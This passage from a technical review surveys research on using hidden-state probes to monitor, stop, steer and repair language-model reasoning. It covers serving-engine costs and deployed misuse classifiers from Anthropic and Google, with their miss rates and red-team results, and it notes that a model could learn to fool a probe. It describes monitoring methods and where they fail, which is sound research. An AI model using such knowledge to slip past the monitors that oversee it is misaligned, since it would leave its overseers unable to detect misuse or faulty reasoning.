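The measure therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has found the answer from one that is stuck, and Mehta and Datta advise against using it to end runs unless a separate check confirms the answer.

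They also built a monitor that predicts from the fourth step of three runs whether a question's runs will be stable, with an AUROC of 0.81. This figure appears to come from an easier version of the task, which uses only the most stable and least stable fifths of the questions. When they split all the questions in half, the same kind of feature reached only 0.73 for Llama, even with all ten runs.

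Telling the agent at the third step to choose a strategy and stick to it did not help either. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but the difference in variation from the unmodified agent was not statistically reliable. Accuracy did not improve, and the agent still consistently failed all four questions that the unmodified agent consistently got wrong.

Comparing the agents' actions may be a better guide to correctness. Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* counted how many different action sequences an agent took over ten runs of the same question. In tests of four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 82 to 87% when the agent took at most two sequences and 41 to 65% when it took four or more. Such measures detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. They need no access to the model's internals, but the controller has to let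 the runs get far enough to differ.

Mehta and Datta suggest that future work directly compare adaptive consistency, an existing method that stops sampling once enough answers agree, with a controller that uses hidden states to allocate samples. The hidden states would be worth using only if they revealed earlier than the answers and actions which questions need more runs.

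## Can a warning from hidden states be used to repair failing reasoning?

Unlike an early stop, a repair changes what the model writes next, by inserting words, steering the hidden states or overriding the choice of a token. It raises accuracy only if the failure is detectable while the model is still writing, the repair turns enough failing traces into successful ones, and it does little harm to traces that would have succeeded anyway.

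### The break-even rule

Suppose a monitor flags a trace. Let P(fail) be the chance that the trace would end in a wrong answer without help, and P(sound) the chance that it would end in a right one. P(fix) is the chance that the intervention rescues a failing trace, and P(break) the chance that it spoils a sound one. Acting on flagged traces raises accuracy when

P(fail) × P(fix) > P(sound) × P(break)

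Since P(sound) = 1 − P(fail), this is the same as

P(fail) > P(break) / (P(fix) + P(break))

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, the share of alarms that must be correct for interventions to fix as many traces as they break. An intervention that fixes 30% of failing traces and breaks 10% of sound ones has a break-even precision of 25%. The rule gives fixes and breaks equal weight and leaves out the extra tokens used.

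Sun and colleagues tested their last-step predictor on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. When the model was about to write its answer and the predictor expected a wrong one, the controller inserted a new "Step" marker, so the model kept reasoning. The predictor flagged 12.3% of the questions, or about 162. Without the marker, the model would have answered 90 of these wrong and about 72 right. The marker fixed 26 of the 90 wrong answers but turned 14 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 questions, or 0.91 percentage points in accuracy.

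Sun and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point, but their counts imply one. P(fix) is 26/90, or 29%, and P(break) is about 14/72, or 19%, so the rule breaks even at a precision of about 40%. The predictor's actual precision was about 56%, well above that, but the gain is still small and uncertain. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time.

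A better predictor would not have helped much. If the predictor had flagged only the 90 failing solutions, the gain would have been 26 questions, or 2.0 points. The main limit was the extra step, which left the other 64 answers wrong.

### Acting on every trace or only on flagged ones

Sun and colleagues also applied each intervention to every question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no intervention. The interventions in the last two rows add a vector to five layers, just before the answer marker, to prolong the reasoning.

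| Intervention | On every question | On flagged questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert a request to double-check step by step | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer the middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

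Unprompted doubt is harmful here because most of the model's answers are right, so P(sound) is high. Sun and colleagues describe gating as a gain of up to 35.4 points over always intervening, but nearly all of that gain comes from not intervening on the other 88% of questions. The best of the six gated results beats no intervention by 0.91 points, and two are slightly worse than no intervention.

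The "Step" row does show that the gate selects the right questions. Inserting the marker for every question lost about 21 correct answers net. Generation was deterministic, so the flagged questions still gained 12, and the unflagged ones must have lost about 33.

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *UPAIR*, tested a controller that can continue, switch approach or stop, and it found a similar contrast with much longer traces. After each paragraph, a small proxy model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the text so far and assigns probabilities to candidate answers. The spread of these probabilities measures uncertainty. When uncertainty has stayed high or low for two steps, the controller computes a second quantity from the reasoning model's hidden states:

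Φ(t) = angle between z(t) and z(t−1) + λ · |I(t) − 2·I(t−1) + I(t−2)|

Here z(t) is the average hidden state over the last quarter of the layers and all tokens so far. I(t) compares the length of the path through those layers with the distance between its ends, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Yan and colleagues treat Φ as a measure of progress, and a value below 0.01 for two steps as a sign that progress has ended. The controller then acts as follows:

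| Uncertainty about the answer | Hidden states | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | Still changing | Continue |
| High | Settled | Switch approach |
| Low | Settled | Stop, if further checks agree |

To prompt a change of approach, the controller alternately raises and lowers the probability of words that signal reflection. This technique comes from CyclicReflex, a method that applies it throughout every trace. The next table compares both methods with unmodified generation, using results averaged here over three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

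| Benchmark | Accuracy, CyclicReflex (points) | Accuracy, UPAIR (points) | Tokens, UPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −1.1 | +1.9 | −27% |
| AIME 2024 | −5.2 | +5.6 | −11% |
| AIME 2025 | −7.4 | +10.4 | −11% |
| GPQA Diamond | −4.2 | +4.4 | −11% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −3.6 | +1.6 | −8% |

UPAIR also beat the best of up to six other methods in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 10 points. These are the largest gains from any controller in this section. The comparison with CyclicReflex suggests that much of the benefit comes from when the controller acts.

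The size of the gains is uncertain. The largest, 16.7 points for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, is five more problems solved out of 30. On MATH-500 with the same model, Yan and colleagues varied the two main thresholds, and their chosen settings were the best in both sweeps. Other settings lost up to 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained, so the chosen settings may be partly overfitted to the test problems.

Their figures for the stalled-reasoning alarm also conflict. In the main analysis, it flags 64.3% of the traces that fail without intervention and 5.4% of those that succeed, and 80.3% of flagged traces fail. In a later comparison of proxy models, the same default proxy flags 82.1% of failing traces and 32.9% of successful ones. Since about 27% of the unmodified answers were wrong, these rates would mean that only about 48% of flagged traces fail. Whether that is enough for repair to help depends on the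 fix and break rates, which Yan and colleagues give only for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. There, UPAIR fixed five problems and broke none, while CyclicReflex fixed two and broke five.

It is also unclear how well Φ measures progress. Because z(t) averages over all tokens so far, it changes less as the trace grows, so Φ will tend to fall even if the reasoning is going well. "Uncertain and settled" may partly mean "uncertain after a long time", which a token counter could detect. Yan and colleagues do describe one case where combining the two signals helped. For the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, 73% of the traces flagged by high uncertainty alone were failures, compared with 92% when the hidden states also had to be settled.

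### When the gate looks for rare events

A gate can also switch off an intervention where it would do harm. To save tokens, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models away from checking their work. The steering vector comes from two trained models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that rebuilds a hidden state from a description. Vitenko took 35 points in one trace where the model was about to express doubt, edited their descriptions to predict an ordinary next step, and averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt states. The controller adds this vector at paragraph breaks.

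Steering Qwen3-1.7B this way cut token use on the GSM8K test by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Asking the model to be concise cut token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. On 128 competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points for models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, presumably in part because some of the suppressed checks were useful.

Vitenko therefore tried to preserve the useful checks. In 1,000 unsteered traces, only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while in 41% the answer was right both before and after. One probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. A second probe, read at every paragraph break, predicted whether a useful check was about to start with an AUROC of 0.84.

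In a live test on 400 hard mathematics questions, the controller skipped steering for four paragraph breaks whenever the second probe predicted a useful check. Vitenko compared this gate with random skipping that left the same share of breaks unsteered. The gate was 1.0 point less accurate than random skipping (95% interval for the difference −2.7 to +0.6) and saved fewer tokens (20.1% versus 29.5%).

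This is partly because useful checks are rare. Suppose the probe catches 70% of useful checks and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.84. Out of 1,000 episodes of doubt, 18 are useful, and the probe catches about 13 of them. It also flags about 196 others, so only 6% of its alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms must be even lower at paragraph breaks, because most paragraphs do not begin a check. The gate probably also skipped steering when the model was about to start a long but useless check, which would account for the lost savings.

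Vitenko also used only useless checks to build a new steering vector for suppressing checks. It performed like the original and was nearly identical to a vector built from useful checks (cosine 0.98 to 0.99), even though a probe could partly distinguish the two kinds of check.

### Steering towards right answers

Steering can also push the model towards correct reasoning directly. Sun and colleagues compressed the hidden states of correct GSM8K solutions to a few dimensions, then averaged them at each step to get an "ideal" path. Before each new step, their controller measured how far the current state was from the ideal one and how much deviation had accumulated over the solution. If either exceeded its threshold, the controller moved the state towards the ideal one.

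Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that took six steps and from 67.69% to 75.38% on problems that took seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65, or 18 in the whole test set. On the longer problems, at least 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. A controller doesn't know in advance how many steps a solution will take, but it could apply this method to every problem because the effect on short ones was small.

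Sun and colleagues also steered the model to make its reasoning longer or shorter. Moderate steering changed accuracy by about one point, while strong steering made the model repeat steps in a loop.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, learned their directions by comparing attempts at the same question. They sampled 32 attempts at each question and divided each attempt into the same number of phases by relative position. For each phase, they trained a linear scorer to rank states from successful attempts above states from failed ones at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't account for the scorer's success.

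The method, PAIR, was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its controller scores the hidden state and adds the phase's direction only if the score is below the 25th percentile for successful training states. The further the score is below that threshold, the more of the direction it adds, up to a limit. The break-even point in the table is calculated from the paper's fix and break rates. Because PAIR monitors every question, that point should be compared with the model's overall failure rate.

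| Task | Accuracy, unsteered → steered | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 84.6% | 38.7% | 3.3% | 8% | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 42.0% → 47.3% | 12.6% | 4.7% | 27% | 58% |
| Logical deduction | 74.6% → 76.0% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 24% | 25% |

On logical deduction, steering corrected more than half of the wrong answers but barely improved accuracy, because three quarters of the answers were already right and steering made nearly a fifth of those wrong.

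He and colleagues state that they used 500 GSM8K test questions, but their steering percentages fit 150 questions for each mathematics task and 75 for logical deduction. If those smaller counts are right, steering fixed 12 answers and broke 4 on GSM8K, fixed 11 and broke 3 on MATH-500, and fixed 11 and broke 10 on logical deduction. The two mathematics results together are unlikely to be due to chance. However, He and colleagues compare steering only with unsteered generation. Steering with a random vector of the same size, the control that Cox and colleagues used, would test whether the learned direction matters.

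Relative position again depends on the trace's final length, and He and colleagues do not explain how the controller assigns a phase to a token before that length is known. This omission matters less because nearly all the gain came from the first phase, which always begins at the start of the trace. Steering only in that phase gave 83.3% on GSM8K and matched the full method on the other two tasks.

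### Readable but not steerable

Nwadike and colleagues looked for a steering direction under much more favorable conditions. In their numbers game, which they call ChainSearch, they can compute exactly whether a position still allows a solution, and linear probes on their 3-million-parameter model predicted its final success with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94. They then tried to turn that information into control, using three kinds of direction:

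- the weights of a linear probe
- the average state of correct cases minus the average state of incorrect ones
- a vector that they optimized directly, with the model frozen, to raise the probability of a correct final answer

They built directions at several kinds of token, including numbers, operators and BACK markers, and at attention heads, layer outputs and other components. They chose settings on validation problems, then generated new answers to 256 or 512 held-out problems with and without steering, for a total of 68,096 paired comparisons over 236 conditions.

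They measured two effects of steering, on whether the next position still allowed a solution and on whether the final answer was right.

No method consistently improved either. In the tests on attention heads, where the directions were most stable from token to token, steering fixed at most 5 final answers out of 256. The averaging method fixed 5 and broke 4, and direct optimization fixed 5 and broke 3. Probe directions applied to all 22 heads fixed 3 and broke 7. Steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering heads chosen for how clearly they separated right from wrong. Reversing a direction did not reverse its effect. Steering at many points in a trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

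These results rule out a large benefit, but a true gain of one or two points would be hard to detect with 256 problems. The comparison of steering strengths also used only 16 validation problems per setting, so the chosen strengths may have been poor. Even a perfect gate would have improved the attention-head results by only about 2 points. The model fails on 74 of the 256 problems (about 29%), and the intervention fixed 5 of those, a P(fix) of about 7%.

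Kirin reached the same conclusion with the looped model Ouro-RLTT. Kirin first checked that steering affected the output as expected. A vector of zero strength changed nothing, and stronger vectors had larger effects, which lasted about 32 tokens. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing the direction, including probe weights, differences between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate. One adapter raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that detected attempts about to rush to a wrong answer.

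In another experiment, Kirin trained an adapter to associate adding a fixed direction with right answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. On 90 held-out questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by +0.8 points (95% interval −3.6 to +5.0). Training the adapter also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

Kirin's probes were more useful for judging finished answers. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of answers that the probe ranked highest, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by surface features such as length and confidence.

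### Why a direction that predicts may not control

Suppose a model stores the result of a calculation in one dimension of its hidden state, and later layers use that dimension to write the answer. A second dimension holds a cleaner copy that no later layer uses. A probe would rely on the second dimension and predict the answer almost perfectly, but adding to that dimension would not change the answer.

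A probe may also detect a symptom of success or failure rather than its cause. If it detects that a problem is difficult, or that the model is about to rush, changing the hidden state to look like that of an easy problem does not make the problem easier. Kirin compares this to moving the needle on a fuel gauge without adding fuel.

Correctness is also a different kind of target from those on which steering has worked well. A direction for "yes" or "stop checking" corresponds to something the model can do in much the same way on any problem. The steps needed for a correct answer differ from problem to problem, and one fixed vector cannot contain a different missing step for each. The gains from PAIR may come from a general habit that helps on many problems, such as a more careful setup, which would fit the finding that steering works best in the first phase.

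A controller that waits for a reliable warning may also be too late to use the most effective intervention. He and colleagues found that their scorers best separated good attempts from bad ones in the last phase, but steering there changed no answers on GSM8K or MATH-500 and slightly lowered accuracy on logical deduction. By then the outcome is nearly settled, which makes it easier to predict but harder to change. Steering earlier can influence more of the text, but early states contain less evidence of failure.

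The best layer for detecting errors may be a poor one for steering. Nwadike and colleagues point out that at the last layer, where many correctness probes operate, the model has already done its computation for that token. A vector added there can change which token comes next, but it affects the computation for later tokens only through that choice. PAIR still steers the last layer, so it must work by influencing which tokens the model chooses.

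Finally, opposite behaviors do not always have opposite directions. When Vitenko reversed the vector that suppresses doubt, the model expressed more doubt, as expected. But a vector built from descriptions edited to predict doubt barely changed the amount of doubt. It was nearly at right angles to the original vector (cosine 0.02), although both came from the same 35 points.

Kirin tested whether the interventions failed because they could not reach the directions that matter. The data did not support this explanation, since the direction separating right from wrong continuations overlapped with the interventions about as much as a random direction would. The test is weak because only 8 of the 344 continuations were correct. Kirin's remaining explanations are that the model transforms a small push in complicated ways, that the pushes were too small, and that nothing in training connects these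 directions to outcomes. Kirin considers the last the most promising to test next, but a model trained to respond to a probe could also learn to fool it.

### Choosing between tokens

A controller can use a probe to change the reasoning without directly editing hidden states. At many points in a trace, several next tokens are plausible, and a probe could help choose among them. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states indicate which choice is most likely to lead to a right answer.

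They define the value of a candidate token as the chance that the model eventually answers correctly if it continues from that token. To estimate it, they append the token to the prefix, generate 128 continuations and measure the share that end in the right answer. They then subtract the average over all plausible candidates at the same point, meaning those to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. If three candidates lead to success 50%, 56% and 62% of the time, their relative values are −6, 0 and +6 points. All candidates share the same prefix, so these differences can't be explained by the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the earlier reasoning.

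The main dataset has 500 mathematics problems, with one prefix per problem and 2,715 candidates for Qwen3-1.7B. Building it required 347,520 continuations. A linear probe reads the model's hidden state for each candidate. On held-out problems, it ranked candidates better than chance, and the best probes did better than rankings based on the model's own token probabilities or on token identity alone. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. Probes also beat chance on two other reasoning models with 8 billion parameters.

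Yang and colleagues then used the probe to guide token choice during generation. This raised the accuracy of the continuations and the chance that at least one of several continuations from the same prefix succeeded. The result is encouraging because it was measured on newly generated text, not only on predictions about stored traces.

However, choosing the best candidate at a single prefix can't gain much. The gap between the best and worst candidates averaged 7.3 points, so picking the best instead of an average one gains less than that. Part of the gap is also sampling noise. An estimate near 50% from 128 continuations has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so five equally good candidates would show an average gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest estimates, or less if the true rate were close to 0 or 100%. The probe's success on new problems is better evidence of real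 differences between candidates than the gap is.

The researchers also chose favorable cases. The model had solved each problem in two to six of eight attempts, and the prefixes ended where its uncertainty about the next token was in the top 5%. A controller can measure that uncertainty, but the difficulty of a problem isn't known in advance.

Choosing between tokens avoids some of the problems with steering. The probe only has to rank tokens to which the model already assigns reasonable probability, so its direction doesn't need to have any causal effect, and the hidden states stay within their usual range. But this method can only help if one of those tokens leads to better reasoning.

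### Why replay cannot test a repair

Replaying stored traces is enough to test a stopping rule or a method for choosing among finished attempts. Kirin generated six full answers to each of 180 logic questions, then replayed a rule that uses a probe to keep the two most promising after 80 tokens and then returns the better one. The rule returned a correct answer on 45.6% of questions, compared with 40.6% when the same probe picked from three full answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

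A repair needs to be tested during generation, because the model writes new text after the intervention. In ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues directly optimized each vector to make the correct answer more probable after the text the model had originally written. When the steered model generated its own text, the same vectors did not reliably improve the answers.

A detector also has to keep working on the text that the intervention produces. Vitenko's gate used a probe trained on unsteered traces but applied it to states that earlier steering had already altered. Vitenko notes that a better gate would have to work under those conditions.

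Generating new text can also change an answer by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a second attempt after a failure will succeed half the time without any intervention, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that success as a fix. Yan and colleagues averaged accuracy over three runs, but their counts of fixed and broken answers could still include such chance changes. Sun and colleagues avoided this source of error by generating deterministically. With random sampling, researchers need a second unsteered run as a control.

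These requirements mean that small gains take a lot of testing to establish. Sun and colleagues' gated intervention changed 40 of 1,319 answers, 26 of them for the better. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 85 changed answers. If answers changed at the same rate, that would take about 2,800 questions, more than twice the size of the GSM8K test set, and every new setting of the controller would need its own run.

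## What does it take to run such a monitor on a deployed model?

A monitor on a deployed model has to read hidden states inside software that serves many users at once, without slowing it down much. A probe needs very little arithmetic, but getting access to the vectors takes more work. Papers on probes often treat this access as requiring no extra work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), for example, assumes that hidden states are available "at no additional computational cost" because the model computes them anyway.

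### Reading hidden states inside a serving engine

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, processes requests from many users in batches. It keeps the stored computations for each request, called the KV cache, in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). As *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) points out, the standard package offers no way to read or change hidden states, so the paper provides a plug-in that does both.

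Researchers usually avoid the problem with two passes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generated its traces with vLLM, then ran the finished text through the model again and recorded the hidden states. Because of causal masking, the second pass should in principle reproduce the original states, but the two passes often run on different software. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that follows the same procedure, reports small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and the library used for the second pass. A probe trained on replayed states may therefore receive slightly different states in live use.

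Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* why reading hidden states during generation disrupts a server. A GPU runs fastest when it repeats a fixed sequence of operations without waiting for the main processor, and ordinary monitoring code interrupts that sequence. Copies of the hidden states also take up memory that the KV cache needs, and moving them off the GPU uses a connection with limited capacity.

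Their system, DMI-Lib, copies the states into a reserved area of GPU memory, which the CPU empties in the background. The overhead was 0.4 to 6.8% in batch processing and about 6% on average in online serving. At 50 tokens per second, a 6% slowdown adds 1.2 milliseconds per token, or 12 seconds to a 10,000-token trace that would otherwise take 200 seconds. When states arrive faster than the connection can carry them, the operator has to pause generation or leave some requests unmonitored.

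Even an ideal monitor is one token behind, because the model computes a token's hidden states only when it processes that token to produce the next one. *STONIC* (2026), a system for measuring models' values, generates one extra, unpublished token so that it can read the hidden states of the last published token.

### How much data a trace produces

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one hidden state takes 8,192 bytes, and all 32 layers take about 262 kilobytes per token. The table shows the sizes for a 10,000-token trace.

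| What the monitor keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every layer at every token | 2.6 GB |
| One layer at every token | 82 MB |
| Four summary vectors per layer, as in *STONIC* | 1 MB |
| One 4-byte probe score per token | 40 KB |
| A running average of the probe score | 4 bytes |

A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second across all its users would produce 2.6 GB of hidden states every second, so a live monitor should reduce them to a few numbers on the GPU. The geometric measures can also be computed this way, because updating Net Change and Cumulative Change requires only three vectors per layer (the first block's average, the previous block's average and the current block's running average) and a total.

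A linear probe can read every layer of a model with little added computation. On all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it needs about 262,000 operations per token, while generating the token takes roughly 16 billion (two per parameter). Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, describe combining the hidden states of all layers as too computationally demanding for real-time use, which is a fair concern for a large classifier.

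An operator may also want to run many monitors at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers together inside vLLM and kept 97 to 98% of vLLM's normal throughput. Each classifier applies a short logical rule to a few yes-or-no features. The system computes these features as each layer runs, so it never stores the full hidden states.

### SpecExit: monitoring with a component that is already there

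*SpecExit*, which Tencent researchers published in September 2025, builds its monitor into speculative decoding, a common method of speeding up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The draft model here already reads the main model's hidden states, so the researchers added three more outputs to its last layer:

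- *confidence*, based on the probabilities of the generated tokens
- *progress*, a value that rises from 0 to 1 over the useful part of the reasoning
- *remaining length*, an estimate of how many more tokens of reasoning the model needs

To create training labels, the researchers cut each finished trace short after successive paragraphs and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They treated everything after the earliest point where it did as redundant. Like the labels for *TERMINATOR*, these mark when the model has settled on its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

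During generation, the controller smooths each signal, giving the new value a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. At the end of a paragraph, it stops the reasoning if confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and the remaining length is below 200 tokens.

The researchers tested SpecExit and DEER, a method that decides when to stop by generating trial answers. The table shows the change in tokens and total running time for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with SpecExit compared to speculative decoding alone and DEER compared to ordinary generation.

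| Benchmark | DEER: tokens | DEER: time | SpecExit: tokens | SpecExit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −32% | +48% | −54% | −46% |
| MATH-500 | −27% | −2% | −28% | −7% |
| AIME | −9% | −10% | −10% | +10% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −20% | +38% | −17% | −29% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0% | +55% | −22% | −35% |
| ARC-Challenge | −44% | +28% | −68% | −57% |

Of six benchmarks, DEER shortened the output on five but ran slower on four because of its trial answers. On the second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was slower on only one, so the slowdown depends on the model.

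The abstract of *SpecExit* reports 66% shorter output and a 2.5-times speed-up. Both figures match one combination of model and benchmark, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K. Across all 12 combinations, the speed-up over speculative decoding alone ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 times, with a median of about 1.6. A few long traces may have caused the slowdown on AIME, since the time was measured over the whole benchmark.

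Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of ordinary generation. Small differences are hard to interpret because speculative decoding alone, which should leave a model's output essentially unchanged, shifted R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 9 points. The choice of smoothing also rests partly on little data. Removing it lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 5.8 points, but 4.2 of those points came from five AIME problems.

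### Probes on live traffic

Anthropic and Google have both published details of probes they built to monitor users' conversations with their models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a method adding one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

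A linear probe reads every layer at each token, and a moving average smooths its score. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues faced the same hindsight problem as researchers who label every token with a trace's outcome. In training, they gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. This weighting gives little influence to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful, and it heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

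Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system's verdicts normally do not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Only about one in 110 of the probe's alarms led to a flag, so the probe would have been unusable on its own at that threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation.

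The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the rate of false refusals. The live figures do not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 deliberate attempts to defeat the system.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues monitor prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares its error rates on test data with those of a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted as a classifier.

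| Error | Linear probe, averaged | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

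The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts, which is the dilution problem described earlier. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining methods. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts on which a probe was uncertain had a lower error than using Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They report that this work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but they give no error rates from live traffic.

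All of this work concerns misuse, not whether the model is reasoning well. Kramár and colleagues also leave open whether a probe could flag a response partway through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers monitoring hidden states at scale, but on transcripts from reinforcement learning, not live conversations. Monitors for reasoning, such as SpecExit and the probe in *The cognitive companion*, remain research systems tested on benchmarks.

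The two-stage design could still be useful for reasoning. A controller could run a probe at every token and ask for a trial answer only when the probe's score is high, which would avoid most of DEER's delay.

### Access and upkeep

Companies that keep their models closed generally don't return hidden states. For example, only Anthropic can run or check a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outside developer who wants to monitor a closed model's reasoning has to rely on the text, if the company shows it, or on token probabilities, which are sometimes available.

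For some purposes, this may be only a small loss. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper describes a narrow role for probes in systems that must raise a flag before the model writes anything.

A probe also works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and needed another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deployment. A text classifier can be reused with a new model more easily. SpecExit needs a suitably trained draft model for each main model, and even a fine-tuning update could shift the hidden states enough to require new thresholds.

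Retraining a linear probe takes little computation, but collecting the data can take a lot. Kramár and colleagues store hidden states from one layer on disk, so they can try many probe designs without rerunning Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues use all layers, and storing those states would take far more space, so they recompute them during training. After a model update, a monitor of reasoning would also need new labeled traces from the updated model and a new check on whether it transfers to other kinds of problem.

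### When the monitor changes the text

Any controller that changes the text or the hidden states has the feedback problem Vitenko noted, because its probe then reads states unlike those it was trained on.

Suppose a probe has learned that "wait" often accompanies trouble, and the controller inserts "wait" whenever the probe raises an alarm. The inserted word may trigger another alarm even if the reasoning has recovered, so the controller inserts it again. Steering can cause the opposite error, making the reasoning look better than it is. Suppose a probe's score, w · h + b, is higher for better reasoning. If the controller adds α·w to the hidden state h before the probe reads it, the score rises by α‖w‖² even if the reasoning has not improved.

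Stopping the reasoning mostly avoids the problem of monitoring a trace that the controller has altered. SpecExit, for example, ends the reasoning once and then stops monitoring. Restarting from the original prompt is also fairly safe, because the new attempt contains nothing that the controller added.

When the monitor triggers repairs, developers could collect traces with the controller switched on and retrain the probe on them. The new probe would trigger different repairs, so they might need several rounds. They would also need to let a random share of traces run without repairs. Otherwise they could not tell how the interrupted traces would have ended, and would gradually lose the data needed to measure false alarms. A shadow deployment does not expose this problem, because its verdicts do not change the text.

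### When is a signal worth its cost?

*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) comes closest to fully describing what it takes to run a monitor, though it does not study hidden states. It divides the text of a trace into segments, local events such as a failed attempt, and longer spans of one activity such as checking. In one experiment on 71 questions, a small separate model labeled these features, and a controller used the labels to decide whether to retrieve more documents or answer.

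The labels helped to predict whether a further analysis would finish within a time limit. But the full system took 7 milliseconds more processor time per decision than a controller that used the text directly, and its answer quality was almost the same (0.5192 against 0.5187 on a scale from 0 to 1). Always retrieving, with no controller, gave better answers (0.5337) but used about 3% more output tokens. Based on these results, the researchers require a live signal to bring enough benefit to justify the time and computation spent observing and analyzing the trace.

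The small model also often mislabeled a plan to check something as a completed check, so a more accurate observer might get better results. Because the researchers replayed saved continuations, the experiment did not test the feedback problem.

A hidden-state probe takes far less computation than that observer, but its overhead must also be counted against the time it saves. If reading the states slows generation by 6%, a stopping rule has to remove more than 5.7% of the tokens to save any time, since 1.06 × (1 − 0.057) is about 1. SpecExit removed more than that in all 12 of its tests, although one run still took longer. In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, the text-based features in *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* cut output by 4% compared with a controller that used length and confidence, which would not be enough to offset a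 6% slowdown.
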